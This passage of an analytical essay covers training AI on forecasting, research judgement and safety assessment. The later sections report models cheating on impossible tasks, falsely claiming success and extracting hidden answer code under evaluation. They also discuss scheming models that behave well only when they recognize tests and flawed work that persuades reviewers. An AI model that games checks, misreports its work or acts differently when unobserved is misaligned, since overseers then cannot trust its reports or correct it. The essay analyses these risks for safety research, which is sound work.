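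Later projects varied the questions and the model's access to evidence. *Training LLMs to Predict World Events (Guest Post with Mantic)*, published by Thinking Machines, describes how the forecasting company Mantic trained a larger open model on research that other agents had collected. In *AlphaBet*, Ye, Zhang and colleagues (2026) let the model search for its own evidence during training. They used *Forecast-Dojo* (2026), an environment in which a model can search the news as it stood on a chosen date.

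| Project | Training questions | Score before and after | Comparison |
|---|---|---|---|
| Turtel and colleagues (2025) | about 110,000 | 0.215 → 0.190 | OpenAI's o1: 0.202 |
| *Future-as-Label* | 5,120 | 0.247 → 0.179 | A model seven times larger: 0.211 |
| Ye and colleagues | 1,028, most asked on several dates | 0.731 → 0.626 | Claude Sonnet 4.6: 0.624 |
| Mantic | about 10,000 | 38.6 → 45.8 (higher is better) | Slightly above Gemini 3 Pro |

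The rows aren't comparable because the test questions and scoring scales differ. Ye and colleagues' questions can have more than two possible answers, so Brier scores can be as high as 2. Mantic used a scale on which always answering 50% earns 0 and a perfect forecast earns 100.

Training on past outcomes clearly improves forecasts, but in these projects it mostly helped modest models catch up with stronger ones. Afifi, Kiulian and colleagues (2026), in *Do Your Own Research*, report that their small model, trained on more than 2,100 Polymarket questions, finished ahead of Claude Opus 4.5, but the scores of 0.254 and 0.256 on 265 questions are effectively a tie. Systems can also forecast well without special training. In autumn 2025 Mantic's system beat the combined forecast of the people in a major tournament, using general-purpose models that, as far as Mantic knew, nobody had trained specifically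 to forecast.

Some forecasting skill also carries over to other tasks. After Chandak and colleagues trained a model on about 52,000 questions written from news articles, its stated confidence also became more reliable on tests of science and general knowledge.

The largest gains can depend on which questions the researchers keep. In *Can Language Models Learn to Forecast Stock Prices?*, Guo, Huang and colleagues (2026) raised a model's score from 27.4 to 54.7 out of 100. But they kept only cases in which the evidence available at the time supported what the stock later did, and nobody can select cases that way in advance. On all 412 candidate cases from the latest period, the model scored 35.2. A smaller trained model scored 25.9, below the 28.3 of a simple rule that follows recent price trends.

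### From short-range questions to long-range ones

None of these projects trained a language model only on short-range questions and then scored it on long-range ones, and there seems to be no published test of this kind. *Future-as-Label* mixed questions with ranges from days to several weeks. Guo and colleagues used ranges from one to 126 trading days, but trained and tested on all of them.

Ye and colleagues compared training a model on forecasts from several dates per event with training it on forecasts from one. The extra dates improved the Brier score by 0.072 for forecasts made more than two weeks before the result and by 0.017 for those made in the last three days. Training therefore helps with the longer-range forecasts in this set, but both versions of the model had trained on early and late forecasts.

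Chandak and colleagues asked about events as far ahead as 2028. Since nobody knows the outcomes yet, they tested whether the answers contradicted each other, as when a model gives "A and B" a higher probability than A alone. They report that training reduced two measures of inconsistency by 44% and 19%, while a post about the project, *OpenForecaster*, gives 15% and 4%. Even the larger reductions are weak evidence of accuracy, because a model that answers 50% to everything passes many such checks.

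*Toto 2.0* (2026) comes closest to a direct test, though with numbers instead of events. It describes five models that continue a series of measurements, such as the load on a server. On artificial mixtures of waves, the smallest model's forecasts became flat or noisy beyond the length it had trained on, while the two largest continued the pattern for twice that length. Larger models may therefore forecast further beyond their training length, but this may not hold for politics, where new parties, laws and wars make the future less repetitive than a mixture of waves.

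Researchers could run the missing experiment now by training a model on questions that resolve within a week and testing it on ones that take six months. They couldn't extend it to ten years with today's models. A past question has to open and resolve after the model's training text ends, so if that text ends a year ago, the questions can span at most a year. Training a model only on much older text would allow longer questions but give it much less to learn from.

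### What the past cannot supply

Even over short ranges, it is hard to hide all later events from a model. *LLM-based Agents for Forecasting and Prediction* (Xu, Tang and colleagues, 2026) distinguishes leaks through the evidence a model receives from leaks through its original training text. *Pitfalls in Evaluating Language Model Forecasters* (Paleka, Goel and colleagues, 2025) gives examples of both. A search for "wuhan" limited to pages from before December 2018 prominently returned the city's virology institute, which became famous only in the pandemic. A version of GPT-4o with a stated cutoff of October 2023 described a meeting from that November after the researchers told it its knowledge extended that far.

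The choice of question can give away the answer too. Suppose someone in 2025 tests a model on a 2021 question about whether Queen Elizabeth would live to be 100. She would have turned 100 in 2026, so if the answer is already known in 2025, it must be no.

More than 40% of the questions Chandak and colleagues had selected contained the answer, and a model trained with these leaks left in got worse at forecasting. *FutureWorld* (2026) instead describes training live on questions as they resolve. This prevents leaks from the future, but training again has to wait for the answers.

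History also contains few independent long-range outcomes. Twenty-five years contain 300 separate months but only two complete, non-overlapping decades. Asking more questions about the same decade helps less than it seems to, because one war or recession affects many answers. If $n$ outcomes have an average correlation of $\rho$ with each other, they are worth about

$$\frac{n}{1+(n-1)\rho}$$

independent ones for estimating an average score. A thousand questions with a correlation of just 0.1 are worth about ten. Paleka and colleagues point out that a model could exploit this by betting everything on one side of an election and making all its other forecasts fit. Half the time it would look brilliant.

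The Brier score also hardly penalizes a model for ignoring rare events. If a disaster has a 1% chance and the model forecasts 0%, its average score is worse by only $0.01^2 = 0.0001$. A logarithmic score penalizes false certainty much more severely, but Mantic found that it made training less stable.

### Predicting is easier to train than choosing

One outcome is enough to grade every forecast a model might have made. If it rained, we can score forecasts of 10%, 50% and 90%, because none of them would have changed the weather. Actions can't all be graded this way, because they can change the outcome. *Narrow Decision Models* (2026) gives the example of sending a message to one department. The result shows whether that department was the right one, but if it wasn't, the result doesn't show which one would have been. Records of real executives' decisions likewise don't show how the alternatives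 would have turned out.

A model can even become an excellent forecaster by learning patterns that would make it a bad decision-maker. Suppose 60% of firms that hire a rescue manager go bankrupt, compared with 5% of other firms. A forecaster should raise its estimate of bankruptcy when a firm hires one. But firms hire rescue managers because they are already in trouble. If 90% of them would have gone bankrupt without one, hiring a rescue manager lowers the risk of bankruptcy, and a chief executive who relied on the forecaster's pattern would wrongly decide against it.

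To learn the difference, a model needs experiments, or records in which similar firms made different choices for reasons unrelated to the outcome. Such evidence is common for website designs but rare for ten-year strategies.

A forecast can change the outcome it predicts when people respond to it. For example, a widely believed prediction that a bank will fail can cause the failure by leading customers to withdraw their money. Xu and colleagues list this feedback as an unsolved problem. Training on past events never rewards a model for influencing them, since they are already over, but it also gives the model no practice at accounting for its own influence.

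### Predicting 1,000 minutes ahead

In an exchange with Ngo, Christiano asked whether to expect a system that makes good predictions over 1, 10 and 100 minutes to do the same over 1,000 minutes. He called this a wide-open empirical question and noted that many machine-learning researchers expect systems to generalize this way.

There are good reasons to expect at least some success. Short-term predictions often require an understanding of long-term matters. For example, knowing that an employee plans to resign in the spring helps a model predict what she will say in the next minute. Language models' training data also includes histories and biographies that describe what happens over decades.

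But some causes act too slowly to noticeably affect a 100-minute forecast. A system that predicts the traffic on a bridge can learn about rush hours from short forecasts made at different times of day, and could link those forecasts to cover the roughly 17 hours in Christiano's example. It would learn almost nothing about metal fatigue, which may close the bridge in 20 years. Small errors also accumulate when a system builds a long forecast out of short ones.

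Christiano mentioned another way to reach longer ranges, which is to train a model to predict its own judgement a minute later. This is a form of *temporal difference learning*. If $V_t$ is the model's judgement at time $t$, training moves it part of the way towards the next one:

$$V_t \leftarrow V_t + \alpha\,(V_{t+1} - V_t).$$

Suppose a model forecasts whether a new bridge will need major repairs within ten years. It gives a probability of 40% today and 50% next year, after it is given an inspection report. With $\alpha = 0.5$, training raises the earlier forecast to 45%, nine years before anyone knows the answer. The later forecast is a useful target because it draws on more evidence. Only the last forecast, made after nine years, has to be trained on the actual outcome.

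The developer can use one year of records from bridges of every age instead of following any single bridge for a decade. Records of the oldest bridges show which ones needed repairs, and records of the younger ones show how bridges change from one year to the next. This assumes that a bridge built today will age like the older ones.

Errors can persist for a long time under this method. Suppose the real chance of repairs is 50%, but the model predicts 80% at every age. Each judgement already matches the next, so updating one towards the other changes nothing, and only the outcomes reveal the mistake. Even with $\alpha = 1$, the first round of training corrects only the last judgement. The second round corrects the one before it, and the correction takes ten rounds to reach the judgement about a new bridge. If no bridge of this design is ten years old yet, the correction can't start, and the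 model keeps predicting 80%.

Small errors can also add up. If the model underestimates its next judgement by two points every year, its first judgement will be 18 points too low, even if the last one is right. Farebrother, Pirotta and colleagues (2025) report in *Temporal Difference Flows* that earlier systems that predict future situations to help agents plan were limited by learning from their own predictions. Their method worked over more than five times the range of earlier ones, but they did not test it on questions about world events.

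Levy instead rewarded a small model for matching current prices on the prediction market Polymarket for 512 questions, so training didn't have to wait for outcomes. After training, the model agreed with the market more closely than Claude 3.5 Sonnet did, whereas models that Levy trained on actual outcomes ended up answering 50% to everything. Matching the market doesn't guarantee accuracy, because a model trained this way learns the traders' mistakes along with their knowledge. It also can't practise on questions that nobody is betting on.

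## Research judgement: choosing what to study without quick feedback

A researcher has to choose which question to study, which experiment to run next and when to drop an idea. As with an executive's decisions, the records show the results of the option chosen but not what the others would have led to. It may take years to find out whether a direction was good, and experts may still disagree then. Researchers call skill at these choices *research taste*.

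Researchers with good taste save money because they choose ideas that are more likely to work. If each experiment costs $1,000 and one idea in ten works, a success costs $10,000 on average. Someone whose ideas work twice as often pays half as much per success. *TastyBench* applies this reasoning to AI research, where a model with good taste could learn more from the same amount of computing power. The question here is whether models that have become very good at checkable work have also acquired taste.

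### Time horizons on checkable work

METR, a nonprofit in Berkeley that tests AI models, publishes the best-known measurements of checkable work. It first estimates how long each task takes a human expert. Then, as METR's *Task-Completion Time Horizons of Frontier AI Models* explains, it fits a logistic curve to each model's results. If $t$ is the length of a task and $h$ is the model's 50% time horizon, the curve has the form

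$$P(\text{success}) = \frac{1}{1+(t/h)^{\beta}},$$

where $\beta$ measures how steeply success falls as tasks get longer. Suppose $\beta$ is 1 and the horizon is 12 hours. The model then has an 80% chance of success on three-hour tasks, but reaches 98% only on tasks of about 15 minutes. METR (2026) warns that some tasks are worth automating only at 98% or more, particularly those where reliability is critical and people can't easily verify the result.

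In January 2026, METR (2026) expanded its collection from 170 to 228 tasks, mostly in software, and re-estimated how fast AI time horizons were growing. These horizons, the length of tasks AI can complete, had doubled about every 196 days since 2019, every 131 days since 2023 and every 89 days since 2024. Only 31 of the tasks would take a person eight hours or more, and METR had timed people on just five of those.

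The time horizons of individual models are much less certain than the trend. Lee (2026), in *Why it's getting harder to measure AI performance*, notes that METR put Claude Opus 4.6 at 12 hours, with a confidence interval from 5 to 66. The model solved some of the hardest tasks in the collection, so METR couldn't determine its limit from the results. ErnestScribbler (2026), in *Robustness check of METR's time horizon trend*, reanalysed the data to allow for errors in the human completion times. The doubling time changed by less than 10%, but a systematic error as large as the typical difference between people would change every horizon by a factor of 2.3.

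A steady doubling time doesn't necessarily mean steady progress in ability either. Fithian (2026), in *On the estimation and validity of AI time horizons*, found that 2-minute and 30-minute tasks are almost equally difficult for AI. Extending the time horizon from 3 minutes to 30 is therefore much easier than extending it from 30 minutes to 5 hours, though both are tenfold increases.

Even automatic grading sometimes needs a person to interpret it. When METR (2026) tested OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol in June, it detected more cheating than in any public model it had tested with the same setup. In one task, the model extracted hidden source code that described the expected answer. METR's estimate of the model's time horizon depended heavily on how METR treated such attempts.

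Witkin's *Against the METR graph* quotes METR's own list of ways its original tasks are unrealistic. Every task can be scored by a program, which restricts the form of the answer and leaves less room for open-ended work and value judgements. None of the tasks involves other agents, and few require efficient use of a limited resource. A research project usually has all these complications, so a long time horizon on the original tasks is weak evidence of research taste.

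### Work that experts had to grade

METR's latest report, *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly* (Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues, 2026), adds much longer tasks, more open-ended ones and some that call for judgement, according to Newsroom America's *METR's Updated Time Horizon Plot Shows AI Gains Continue on Verifiable Tasks* (2026), which summarizes coverage in *MIT Technology Review*.

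In one of these, models designed new tests of AI systems, and METR's researchers scored the designs. Newsroom America reports that METR's staff considered none of them useful. It also reports that newer models such as Anthropic's Claude Opus 5.5 had reached "borderline above the bar", while models a year earlier were "clearly below the bar". Both reports can be true if the bar is lower than being useful to METR. Models have improved at this work, but we can't calculate a doubling time from verbal ratings like these. Matt Putz of METR expects trends on hard-to-verify tasks to remain difficult to establish.

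METR's researchers also graded proposals rather than results. A test can look well designed but fail to measure what its designer intended, and this may become clear only after people have used it on many models. So the researchers' scores could serve as a training proxy for good test design, but they are not the final measure of it.

In the other task, models scored philosophical arguments and did worse than people. The task probably uses the Language Model Conceptual Argumentation dataset, which METR (2026) had used to test Opus 5.5 in September. *A dataset of rated conceptual arguments* (Cooper, Oesterheld and colleagues, 2025) introduced this dataset for questions that have no accessible right answer and no widely accepted method of finding one. The dataset relies on the idea that arguments are easier to judge than conclusions. For example, people who disagree about whether a moral theory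 is true can often agree that a particular objection misunderstands it.

The dataset contains 951 critiques of 442 positions, which experts rated from 0 to 1 for strength, clarity and several other qualities. One position tries to derive a moral conclusion from facts alone:

1. One of Aunt Dahlia's beliefs is that Bertie ought to marry Madeline.
2. All of Aunt Dahlia's beliefs are true.
3. So Bertie ought to marry Madeline.

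One critique is that the first premise already contains an "ought". Three experts gave it overall scores of 0, 0 and 0.05, since the premise only reports what somebody believes, but Claude Opus 4 rated its strength at 0.9. Another critique, of the second premise, is that anyone who calls all of Aunt Dahlia's beliefs true has already endorsed her moral beliefs. The experts gave this one scores of 0.95 to 1.

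Cooper and colleagues measure a model's errors by comparing critiques of the same position in pairs. If $h_i$ is the expert's score for critique $i$ and there are $N$ pairs,

$$\text{error} = \frac{1}{N}\sum_{i<j} |h_i-h_j|\cdot\mathbb{1}[\text{the model ranks } i \text{ and } j \text{ in the wrong order}].$$

Reversing the two critiques above costs about 1, while reversing critiques that the expert scored at 0.35 and 0.30 costs only 0.05.

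The reference scores come mainly from one person, Emery Cooper, who rated 946 of the critiques. A model can therefore lose points for reasoning badly or for not sharing Cooper's philosophical intuitions. The experts discussed their largest disagreements and could add revised ratings, but Cooper and colleagues acknowledge that some subjectivity remains.

They also found that generally more capable models usually did better, but that letting a model reason before answering typically didn't help. Reasoning models had by then improved rapidly at mathematics and coding, which suggests that what they learned there did not carry over well to judging arguments. The evidence comes only from 2025 models, and mostly from a simple prompt. When the prompt included examples, models reasoned more thoroughly and avoided some of their mistakes.

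### Choosing the next experiment

A model that chooses its own experiments gets quicker feedback than one that designs tests for METR, provided each experiment is short. The model can respond to a failed experiment by trying something else, but a flaw in a proposed test may go unnoticed until an expert reads the proposal.

| Task | What shows whether an idea was good | How soon |
|---|---|---|
| Choosing a short experiment | The experiment's result | During the task |
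| Designing a test for METR | Researchers' opinions at first, then experience of using the test | After submission, and perhaps much later |
| Rating a philosophical argument | Experts' opinions | After they have read and discussed it |

But quick feedback doesn't guarantee success. In the NanoGPT speedrun, volunteers compete to train a language model in the shortest possible time, so they can test every idea by timing it. The Decoder's *METR introduces a new metric* reports that 82 improvements cut the time from about 45 minutes to under two. METR estimated that each further 1% speedup took a person about 16 hours and cost about $2,500. Most of that time went into ideas that didn't work.

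METR let six models try to improve on a contest record from March 2026, spending up to $10,000 per run. At the human rate, $10,000 would buy an improvement of about 4%. Opus 4.8 achieved about 1.5% and GPT-5.5 about 1%. The apparent gains of two older models, GPT-5 and Opus 4.1, turned out to be random noise. The contest's maintainer thought about 70% of the AI ideas were usable in principle, but many were not very original.

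These models are older than Opus 5.5, and people had found about 77 of the improvements before the models began. Still, the models had little success on a research problem with an objective measure of progress, so a shortage of reliable grades can't explain all of AI's difficulties with research.

### Research inside AI organizations

Data from AI companies show how well models do the jobs researchers actually give them. OpenAI's *Research acceleration* estimates that between March and October 2026 its agents' success rate rose from 23% to 46% on tasks that take a person two to four hours, and from 13% to 35% on tasks that take four to eight.

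We can use METR's formula to turn these rates into rough time horizons, taking 2.8 and 5.7 hours as typical lengths for the two groups.

| Month | 50% horizon | 80% horizon |
|---|---|---|
| March | 51 minutes | 13 minutes |
| October | 2 hours 13 minutes | 16 minutes |

The 80% figures are especially uncertain because they extend the curve far below two hours. They suggest that agents became much better at sometimes completing long tasks, but hardly better at reliably completing short ones. This is a serious limitation on hard-to-evaluate work, because someone has to find out which attempts failed.

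In *The Most Important Charts in AI are Wrong*, Naam also arrives at a horizon of 16 minutes for OpenAI, after adjusting for ambiguous tasks and faulty tools, and about nine minutes for Google. Horizons extrapolated from METR's benchmark are 33 and 41 times as long. Part of the gap arises because METR timed generally skilled programmers, and a specialist can be up to ten times as fast. Even after dividing by ten, the extrapolations are three or four times too long.

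Success at OpenAI also varies by type of work. Agents succeeded at 79% of tasks that involved monitoring training runs, but at only 25% of those that involved writing code for the systems that run finished models. TechRadar's *OpenAI claims AI agents now complete nearly half of two-to-four-hour research tasks* gives 69% for communication. Checkability alone doesn't explain these differences, because agents did better at communication even though tests can check code more easily than they can check a memo. The code may be harder to write or depend on details of OpenAI's systems that the agents didn't know. Colleagues may also accept a mediocre memo more readily than broken software.

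TechRadar adds that agents still struggle with research judgement and experiment planning, and that their apparently finished work can contain mistakes that take people a lot of effort to correct. If graders miss these mistakes, training will reward work that only looks finished.

### Training on signs of good research

A developer that can't wait to see where research leads has to reward some earlier sign of quality, such as experts' preferences. Anthropic's AI Safety Taste Evaluation contains 92 pairs of proposals for AI safety experiments, and a model has to predict which proposal in each pair experienced researchers prefer. Anthropic estimates that researchers agree with its labels 77% of the time. With so few pairs, a model whose true rate of agreement was also 77% could score anywhere from about 68% to 86% by chance.

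Anthropic looked for cases where researchers agree. This makes the labels more reliable but leaves out many proposals that divide experts, some of which may be the most original. Researchers may also prefer a proposal that would have taught them less than the alternative.

Training on preferences can widen that gap. Suppose a proposal's score $s$ is the sum of its real quality $q$ and a superficial appeal $a$, such as confident writing. If the two are independent and normally distributed with averages of zero,

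$$\mathbb{E}[q\mid s] = \frac{\sigma_q^2}{\sigma_q^2+\sigma_a^2}\,s.$$

When proposals vary as much in appeal as in quality, quality accounts for only half of a very high score, on average. This is the effect of selecting from existing proposals. Training can also change what a model writes, and if appeal is easier to improve than quality, most of the model's progress may be in appeal.

Experts' ratings of individual arguments are more detailed, but they are slow to collect, and a model trained on them can also learn shortcuts. In the dataset by Cooper and colleagues, rating a critique of a short position takes about 5 to 15 minutes. Grading 100,000 rollouts by hand at that rate would take 8,000 to 25,000 hours, so a developer would probably train another model to imitate the raters. But the long critiques that Cooper and colleagues wrote themselves are almost always strong, while model-written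 ones are disproportionately weak. The grading model could therefore do well by recognizing who wrote a critique, without understanding the argument.

Citations are available for millions of papers and reflect many people's opinions, but they take years to accumulate and depend on how many people work on a topic and how famous the researchers are. A model rewarded for predicted citations could learn to choose crowded topics. It would also learn nothing from projects that researchers considered but never began, because those have no citations.

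Experimental outcomes are the most objective of these signals and can be quick. But an experiment can succeed and still answer a question that doesn't matter. Random variation can also make a change look like an improvement when it isn't. In METR's speedrun trial, a reward for apparent speedups would have favoured GPT-5 and Opus 4.1 for improvements that didn't exist. Repeating each measurement reduces such errors but makes training slower and more expensive.

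A developer could also compare a model's choices with the ones researchers made during real projects. According to the blog post *Taste Is the Next Capability AI Will Crack*, Anthropic found that the model's proposed next step was judged better than the researcher's in 50% of cases for Opus 4.7 and 60% for Claude Mythos. These results are encouraging for choices within an existing project, but they don't show whether the model would have chosen the right project.

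Old examples may also teach a model to make choices that used to be good. A commenter on *Research is exploration* asks how quickly research taste loses its value as a field advances. A model that learned from the AI research of 2020 might keep proposing experiments whose results are already known. If taste loses its value quickly, developers need a constant supply of new grades, and the feedback that takes longest to arrive is the least useful.

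### An objection from 2022

In 2022, the AI researcher Ajeya Cotra described a scenario in which a company trains a general-purpose model on many kinds of tasks until it can do research and development, and eventually loses control of it. One objection was that research would be a poor task for RL because its rewards are sparse and its episodes are very long.

The objection still holds for a complete multi-year project, where results arrive as slowly as they do for an executive. But models have become useful in research without practising whole projects. A project contains many smaller jobs, such as fixing code or monitoring a training run, whose results arrive within hours.

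Some evidence suggests that this help has already sped up AI development. Infobae's *Anthropic no ha puesto freno a la IA* (2026) describes METR's review of Anthropic's internal data from August to October. METR estimated that by October 2026 Anthropic was improving its models on well-defined tasks about twice as fast as it had between March 2024 and October 2025, with a plausible range of 1.3 to 3 times. It attributed roughly 80% of the acceleration to the use of AI, though with great uncertainty. In the public version, Anthropic removed most of the evidence that METR considered most useful, so outsiders can't check the estimate properly.

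The review doesn't show that AI has learned to direct research. Anthropic's staff told METR that they used models mainly as assistants, although METR saw signs that fully autonomous contributions would soon matter more. METR also cautioned that its measure covers tasks that are easy to verify and may exaggerate the real improvement. So the objection was right about a problem with training on whole projects, but it was a poor basis for predicting how much AI could contribute while people still directed the research.

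### Why models do worse on judgement

A lack of training signal is only one possible reason for the gap between checkable work and work that needs judgement. The model may lack context, such as what the organization has already tried and what its readers care about. Or the judgement tasks may be harder, for people as well as for models.

The philosophy results favour the first explanation. Short arguments like the one about Aunt Dahlia contain almost everything a reader needs, so missing context can't explain much of the error. The low success rate at OpenAI on code for running models fits missing context or difficulty better, since tests can grade much of that code. The speedrun points to difficulty, because the models had a clear goal and a clock. The weak test designs fit all three explanations, because METR's researchers know what their organization needs better than the models do, designing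 tests is difficult, and no program can grade the designs.

Comparing different tasks can't settle the question because they differ in too many ways, so a better experiment would give two groups of models the same tasks. One group would get only the instructions, and the other would also get everything an employee would know, including old drafts and records of failed projects. If the second group did much better, missing context would explain part of the gap, and developers could narrow it without new training.

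Researchers could test the effect of training signal by giving two copies of the same model equal amounts of further training. One would practise on research tasks that experts had graded carefully, and the other on checkable tasks of similar length and difficulty. New experts would then grade both copies' answers to unseen research problems without knowing which copy wrote which. If the first copy did clearly better, a shortage of good grades would be at least part of the explanation. If it did no better, the cause could be the difficulty of the work or expert grades that were too poor to learn from. Researchers could tell these possibilities apart only by following some of the proposed projects long enough to see which succeeded.

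## Judging whether a more capable AI is safe: work that reviewers misjudge

Before a company releases a new AI model, someone has to decide whether it is safe. Companies already use AI agents for some of the testing that informs this decision, and may eventually rely on agents to make the decision itself. Bowkis and colleagues ask what could go wrong even if the agents aren't trying to sabotage the work.

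The target task is to estimate the probability that the next model is not *scheming* (covertly and strategically pursuing a hidden objective). The estimate must be calibrated, so that about 99% of the models given a 99% chance of being safe are safe. In the plan that Bowkis and colleagues examine, each model that passes helps assess its successor, so a mistake about one model can lead to mistakes about later ones.

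Developers can't learn to judge safety from real releases. If a released model did serious harm, they would learn that it was unsafe too late to prevent that harm. There are also too few releases to learn from. Five releases without a disaster are 95% likely if each carries a 1% risk and 59% likely if each carries a 10% risk, so a clean record is only weak evidence that the risk is the lower one. *Automating alignment may be harder than automating capabilities*, a note written for the UK AI Security Institute's alignment team, suggests that a lack of safe feedback from outcomes could make safety research harder to automate than capabilities research.

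### Unclear criteria and mistaken judges

Bowkis and colleagues call a task *crisp* if people can verify success and experts reliably agree on the answer, as with a mathematical proof. A *fuzzy* task lacks clear criteria, but it may still be easy to grade. For example, nobody can write exact rules for recognizing a bus in a photograph, but people agree about which photographs show one, so developers can train on their answers.

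Fuzzy tasks become dangerous when people systematically misjudge them, because asking more people then makes the majority verdict less likely to be right. If 101 reviewers vote on whether a study is sound, and each independently has a 60% chance of being right, the majority is right about 98% of the time. If a common misconception lowers each reviewer's chance to 40%, the majority is right only about 2% of the time.

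Whole fields have made such mistakes. Most nineteenth-century physicists believed that light travels through a substance called the aether, and gave up the idea only after an experiment by Michelson and Morley in 1887 and Einstein's theory of relativity in 1905. Physicists could safely be wrong for decades while they kept testing, but a company may find out that it was wrong about a model's safety only after releasing it.

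### Why approval rewards the errors that reviewers miss

If developers train a model on reviewers' approval, the errors that remain will mostly be ones reviewers don't notice. Suppose a model writes 100 research reports, of which 60 are sound, 20 contain obvious errors and 20 contain subtle ones. Reviewers approve every sound report but catch 90% of the obvious errors and only 10% of the subtle ones. They therefore approve 80 reports, including 2 with obvious errors and 18 with subtle ones.

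If training makes the model's next reports resemble the approved ones, 25% of them will be faulty, down from 40%. The improvement will look much larger than it is to reviewers, because they will reject only 4.5% of reports, down from 20%. Nine out of ten of the remaining errors will now be subtle.

A model may also make errors unlike any that people make. For example, an agent testing a model might name a file "scheming_test.py" and so reveal to that model that it is being tested. A reviewer who has never seen a human researcher do this may not think to look for it.

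Models already misreport their work. Bowkis and colleagues cite tests on impossible programming tasks, in which Claude Opus 4.7 tried to cheat 45% of the time and GPT-5.5 falsely reported success in 29% of attempts. The testers could recognize these failures because they knew the tasks had no honest solution, but someone reviewing a new safety argument doesn't know in advance whether it is correct.

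Reviewers who know about this problem may give AI-written research less weight. They would then learn little from a great deal of research, which is wasteful but doesn't create false confidence. But it is hard to decide how much less weight to give it, because reviewers don't know how many errors they miss.

### Predicting honesty tests instead of designing them

Developers could instead train a model on a proxy task, such as predicting the results of existing honesty tests rather than designing new ones. A program can check each prediction against the recorded result. A model that predicts well may have learned what makes other models lie, which would also help it design new tests.

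According to Bowkis and colleagues, the proxy works only if three conditions hold:

1. *The tasks are linked.* Good performance at predicting results reliably indicates good performance at designing tests.
2. *The link survives deployment.* It still holds in the situations the model meets in use.
3. *Performance survives deployment.* The model remains good at the work in those situations.

Bowkis and colleagues worry less about deployment than about the original link, because methods such as online learning can narrow the difference between training and use. Online learning can keep a model's predictions accurate as the results of new tests come in. It helps less with preserving the link, because checking the link also requires grades for the test designs.

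Developers lack those grades from the start. Suppose two models each predict 90% of test results correctly. One has learned that models tend to lie when telling the truth would lose them a reward. The other has learned which families of models usually fail which tests. The first model is much more likely to design a good new test, but their prediction scores are identical. To tell them apart, the developer would have to grade their designs, but reviewers can't do that reliably, which is why the developer is using a proxy. The term $\lambda$ in Ben-David and colleagues' bound presents the same problem.

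Models may also recognize all the existing tests as tests and behave well for that reason. Even a perfect predictor would then predict only how models behave when they believe they are being tested.

Researchers can grade some test designs by training a model to lie about certain topics and checking whether the test catches the lies. But someone then has to judge whether that model resembles one that learned to lie by accident. Bowkis and colleagues expect experts to find such judgements difficult too.

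### Ten studies that share one doubtful assumption

A safety assessment can be wrong even if every study behind it is correct. Bowkis and colleagues imagine ten papers that each provide evidence that a new model isn't scheming but all assume the same theory of how AI agents behave.

Suppose, for example, that the new model is equally likely to be safe or scheming before anyone studies it. A safe model passes every study. If the theory is right, a scheming model has a 50% chance of passing each study, independently of the others. There is a 10% chance that the theory is wrong, in which case the studies can't detect scheming and a scheming model passes them all. A scheming model's chance of passing any one study is therefore 0.9 × 0.5 + 0.1 × 1 = 55%.

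An assessor who treats the ten studies as independent puts a scheming model's chance of passing all of them at $0.55^{10}$, or about 0.25%. The correct figure is

$$0.9\times 0.5^{10} + 0.1 \approx 10.1\%,$$

because if the theory is wrong, it is wrong in all ten studies at once. If $m$ is the chance that a scheming model passes everything, Bayes' rule gives the probability that a model with a perfect record is scheming as $m/(1+m)$.

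| Studies passed | Estimated risk of scheming, assuming independence | Actual risk |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 35% | 35% |
| 3 | 14% | 18% |
| 10 | 0.25% | 9.2% |
| 100 | practically zero | 9.1% |

After ten studies, the actual risk is about 36 times the estimate. Another 90 studies of the same kind would barely change the actual risk. But one more study that doesn't depend on the theory and catches half of all scheming models would cut it from 9.2% to 4.8%. So what the studies have in common matters more to an assessor than how many there are.

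Research by AI agents is likely to overlap more than research by people, because copies of a model share the same training. Some overlaps, such as two papers using the same technique, are easy to see, but others are not. An agent could simplify the assessment by picking out a few key papers, but the result would then depend on its judgement about which papers matter.

### Whether research is easier to judge than to produce

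In a 2023 talk, *Supervising AI on Hard Tasks*, the alignment researcher Jan Leike said that evaluating work is usually easier than producing it, which he saw as a reason for optimism. A programmer may struggle to find a bug in a large program, but can quickly confirm one when someone points to the faulty line and an input that triggers it. Leike thinks alignment research is also easier to evaluate than to produce. If it weren't, researchers with good ideas would have great trouble convincing anyone else.

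This comparison doesn't show that evaluation is reliable enough. A reviewer who could never have written a safety argument may still recognize 70% of bad ones, but a company that relied on that reviewer to release a model would be taking a large risk. Leike acknowledged that AI would have an incentive to produce proposals that look good to people but contain flaws they can't easily find.

Leike hopes to extend human judgement in stages. People would first train an assistant on tasks they can grade alone, such as finding bugs, which they can confirm. They would then use it to help grade harder tasks, such as writing a whole program, and use those grades to train a more capable assistant. At each stage they need to know when to trust the assistant. A model might detect that a task is too hard for people to check before they notice, and then act as it would without supervision.

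By January 2026 Leike had moved to Anthropic, and reported in *Alignment is not solved* that the company's oversight research had made little progress on hard, fuzzy tasks. But Leike thought people might not need to solve that problem first. Researchers have found ways to measure progress in many areas of alignment, and they only have to build an AI that is as good as they are at alignment research and that they can trust to do it well, rather than align a superintelligence themselves. Leike expects people to be able to read and understand that AI's work because it is in their own field.

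A commenter on *Alignment is not solved* replied that human science corrects its errors because separate groups make different ones, while copies of one model may all make the same mistake. Research also involves too many small judgements, even about what to plot, for anyone to check them all. Reviewers who can read the work can still miss a mistake they share. For example, people who believed the doubtful theory behind the ten studies could read them carefully many times without questioning it.

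### Carlsmith's case for automating safety research

In *Can we safely automate alignment research?* (2025), the philosopher Joe Carlsmith argues that companies should try to automate alignment research despite the risks. If AI speeds up the development of more capable AI while safety research depends on a limited number of people working at human speed, there may not be enough time to make the new systems safe.

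Carlsmith is fairly hopeful about *empirical* research, where experiments can expose a wrong idea, and less hopeful about *conceptual* research, where people can do little except think about the question. His plan is to automate empirical research first and use it to develop better ways of judging conceptual research. A safety assessment needs both kinds, because experiments can show how often a model lies during tests but can't fully settle what that implies about how a more capable model will behave outside tests.

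People can also judge the process that produced a piece of work instead of the work itself. In Carlsmith's example, a detective believes a detailed alibi partly because the suspect seems unable to invent one. Researchers trust a colleague's results partly because they know the colleague is trying to get things right. To gather such evidence about an AI, developers could train it on problems of difficulty level 1 and test it at level 2, where they can still grade the answers. Its performance there would be evidence about how it does at level 3, where they can't grade them. This fails if the AI is scheming and behaves well only where it expects people to check.

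In an earlier report on scheming, Carlsmith explained that people who can recognize a good next step can use an AI to follow a long plan they could never have devised. But if the AI can persuade them to reward steps that don't work, they get plans that look good and fail. A business may lose money this way, but a safety assessment that looks good and is wrong can lead a company to release a dangerous model.

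### Dividing the question, or debating it

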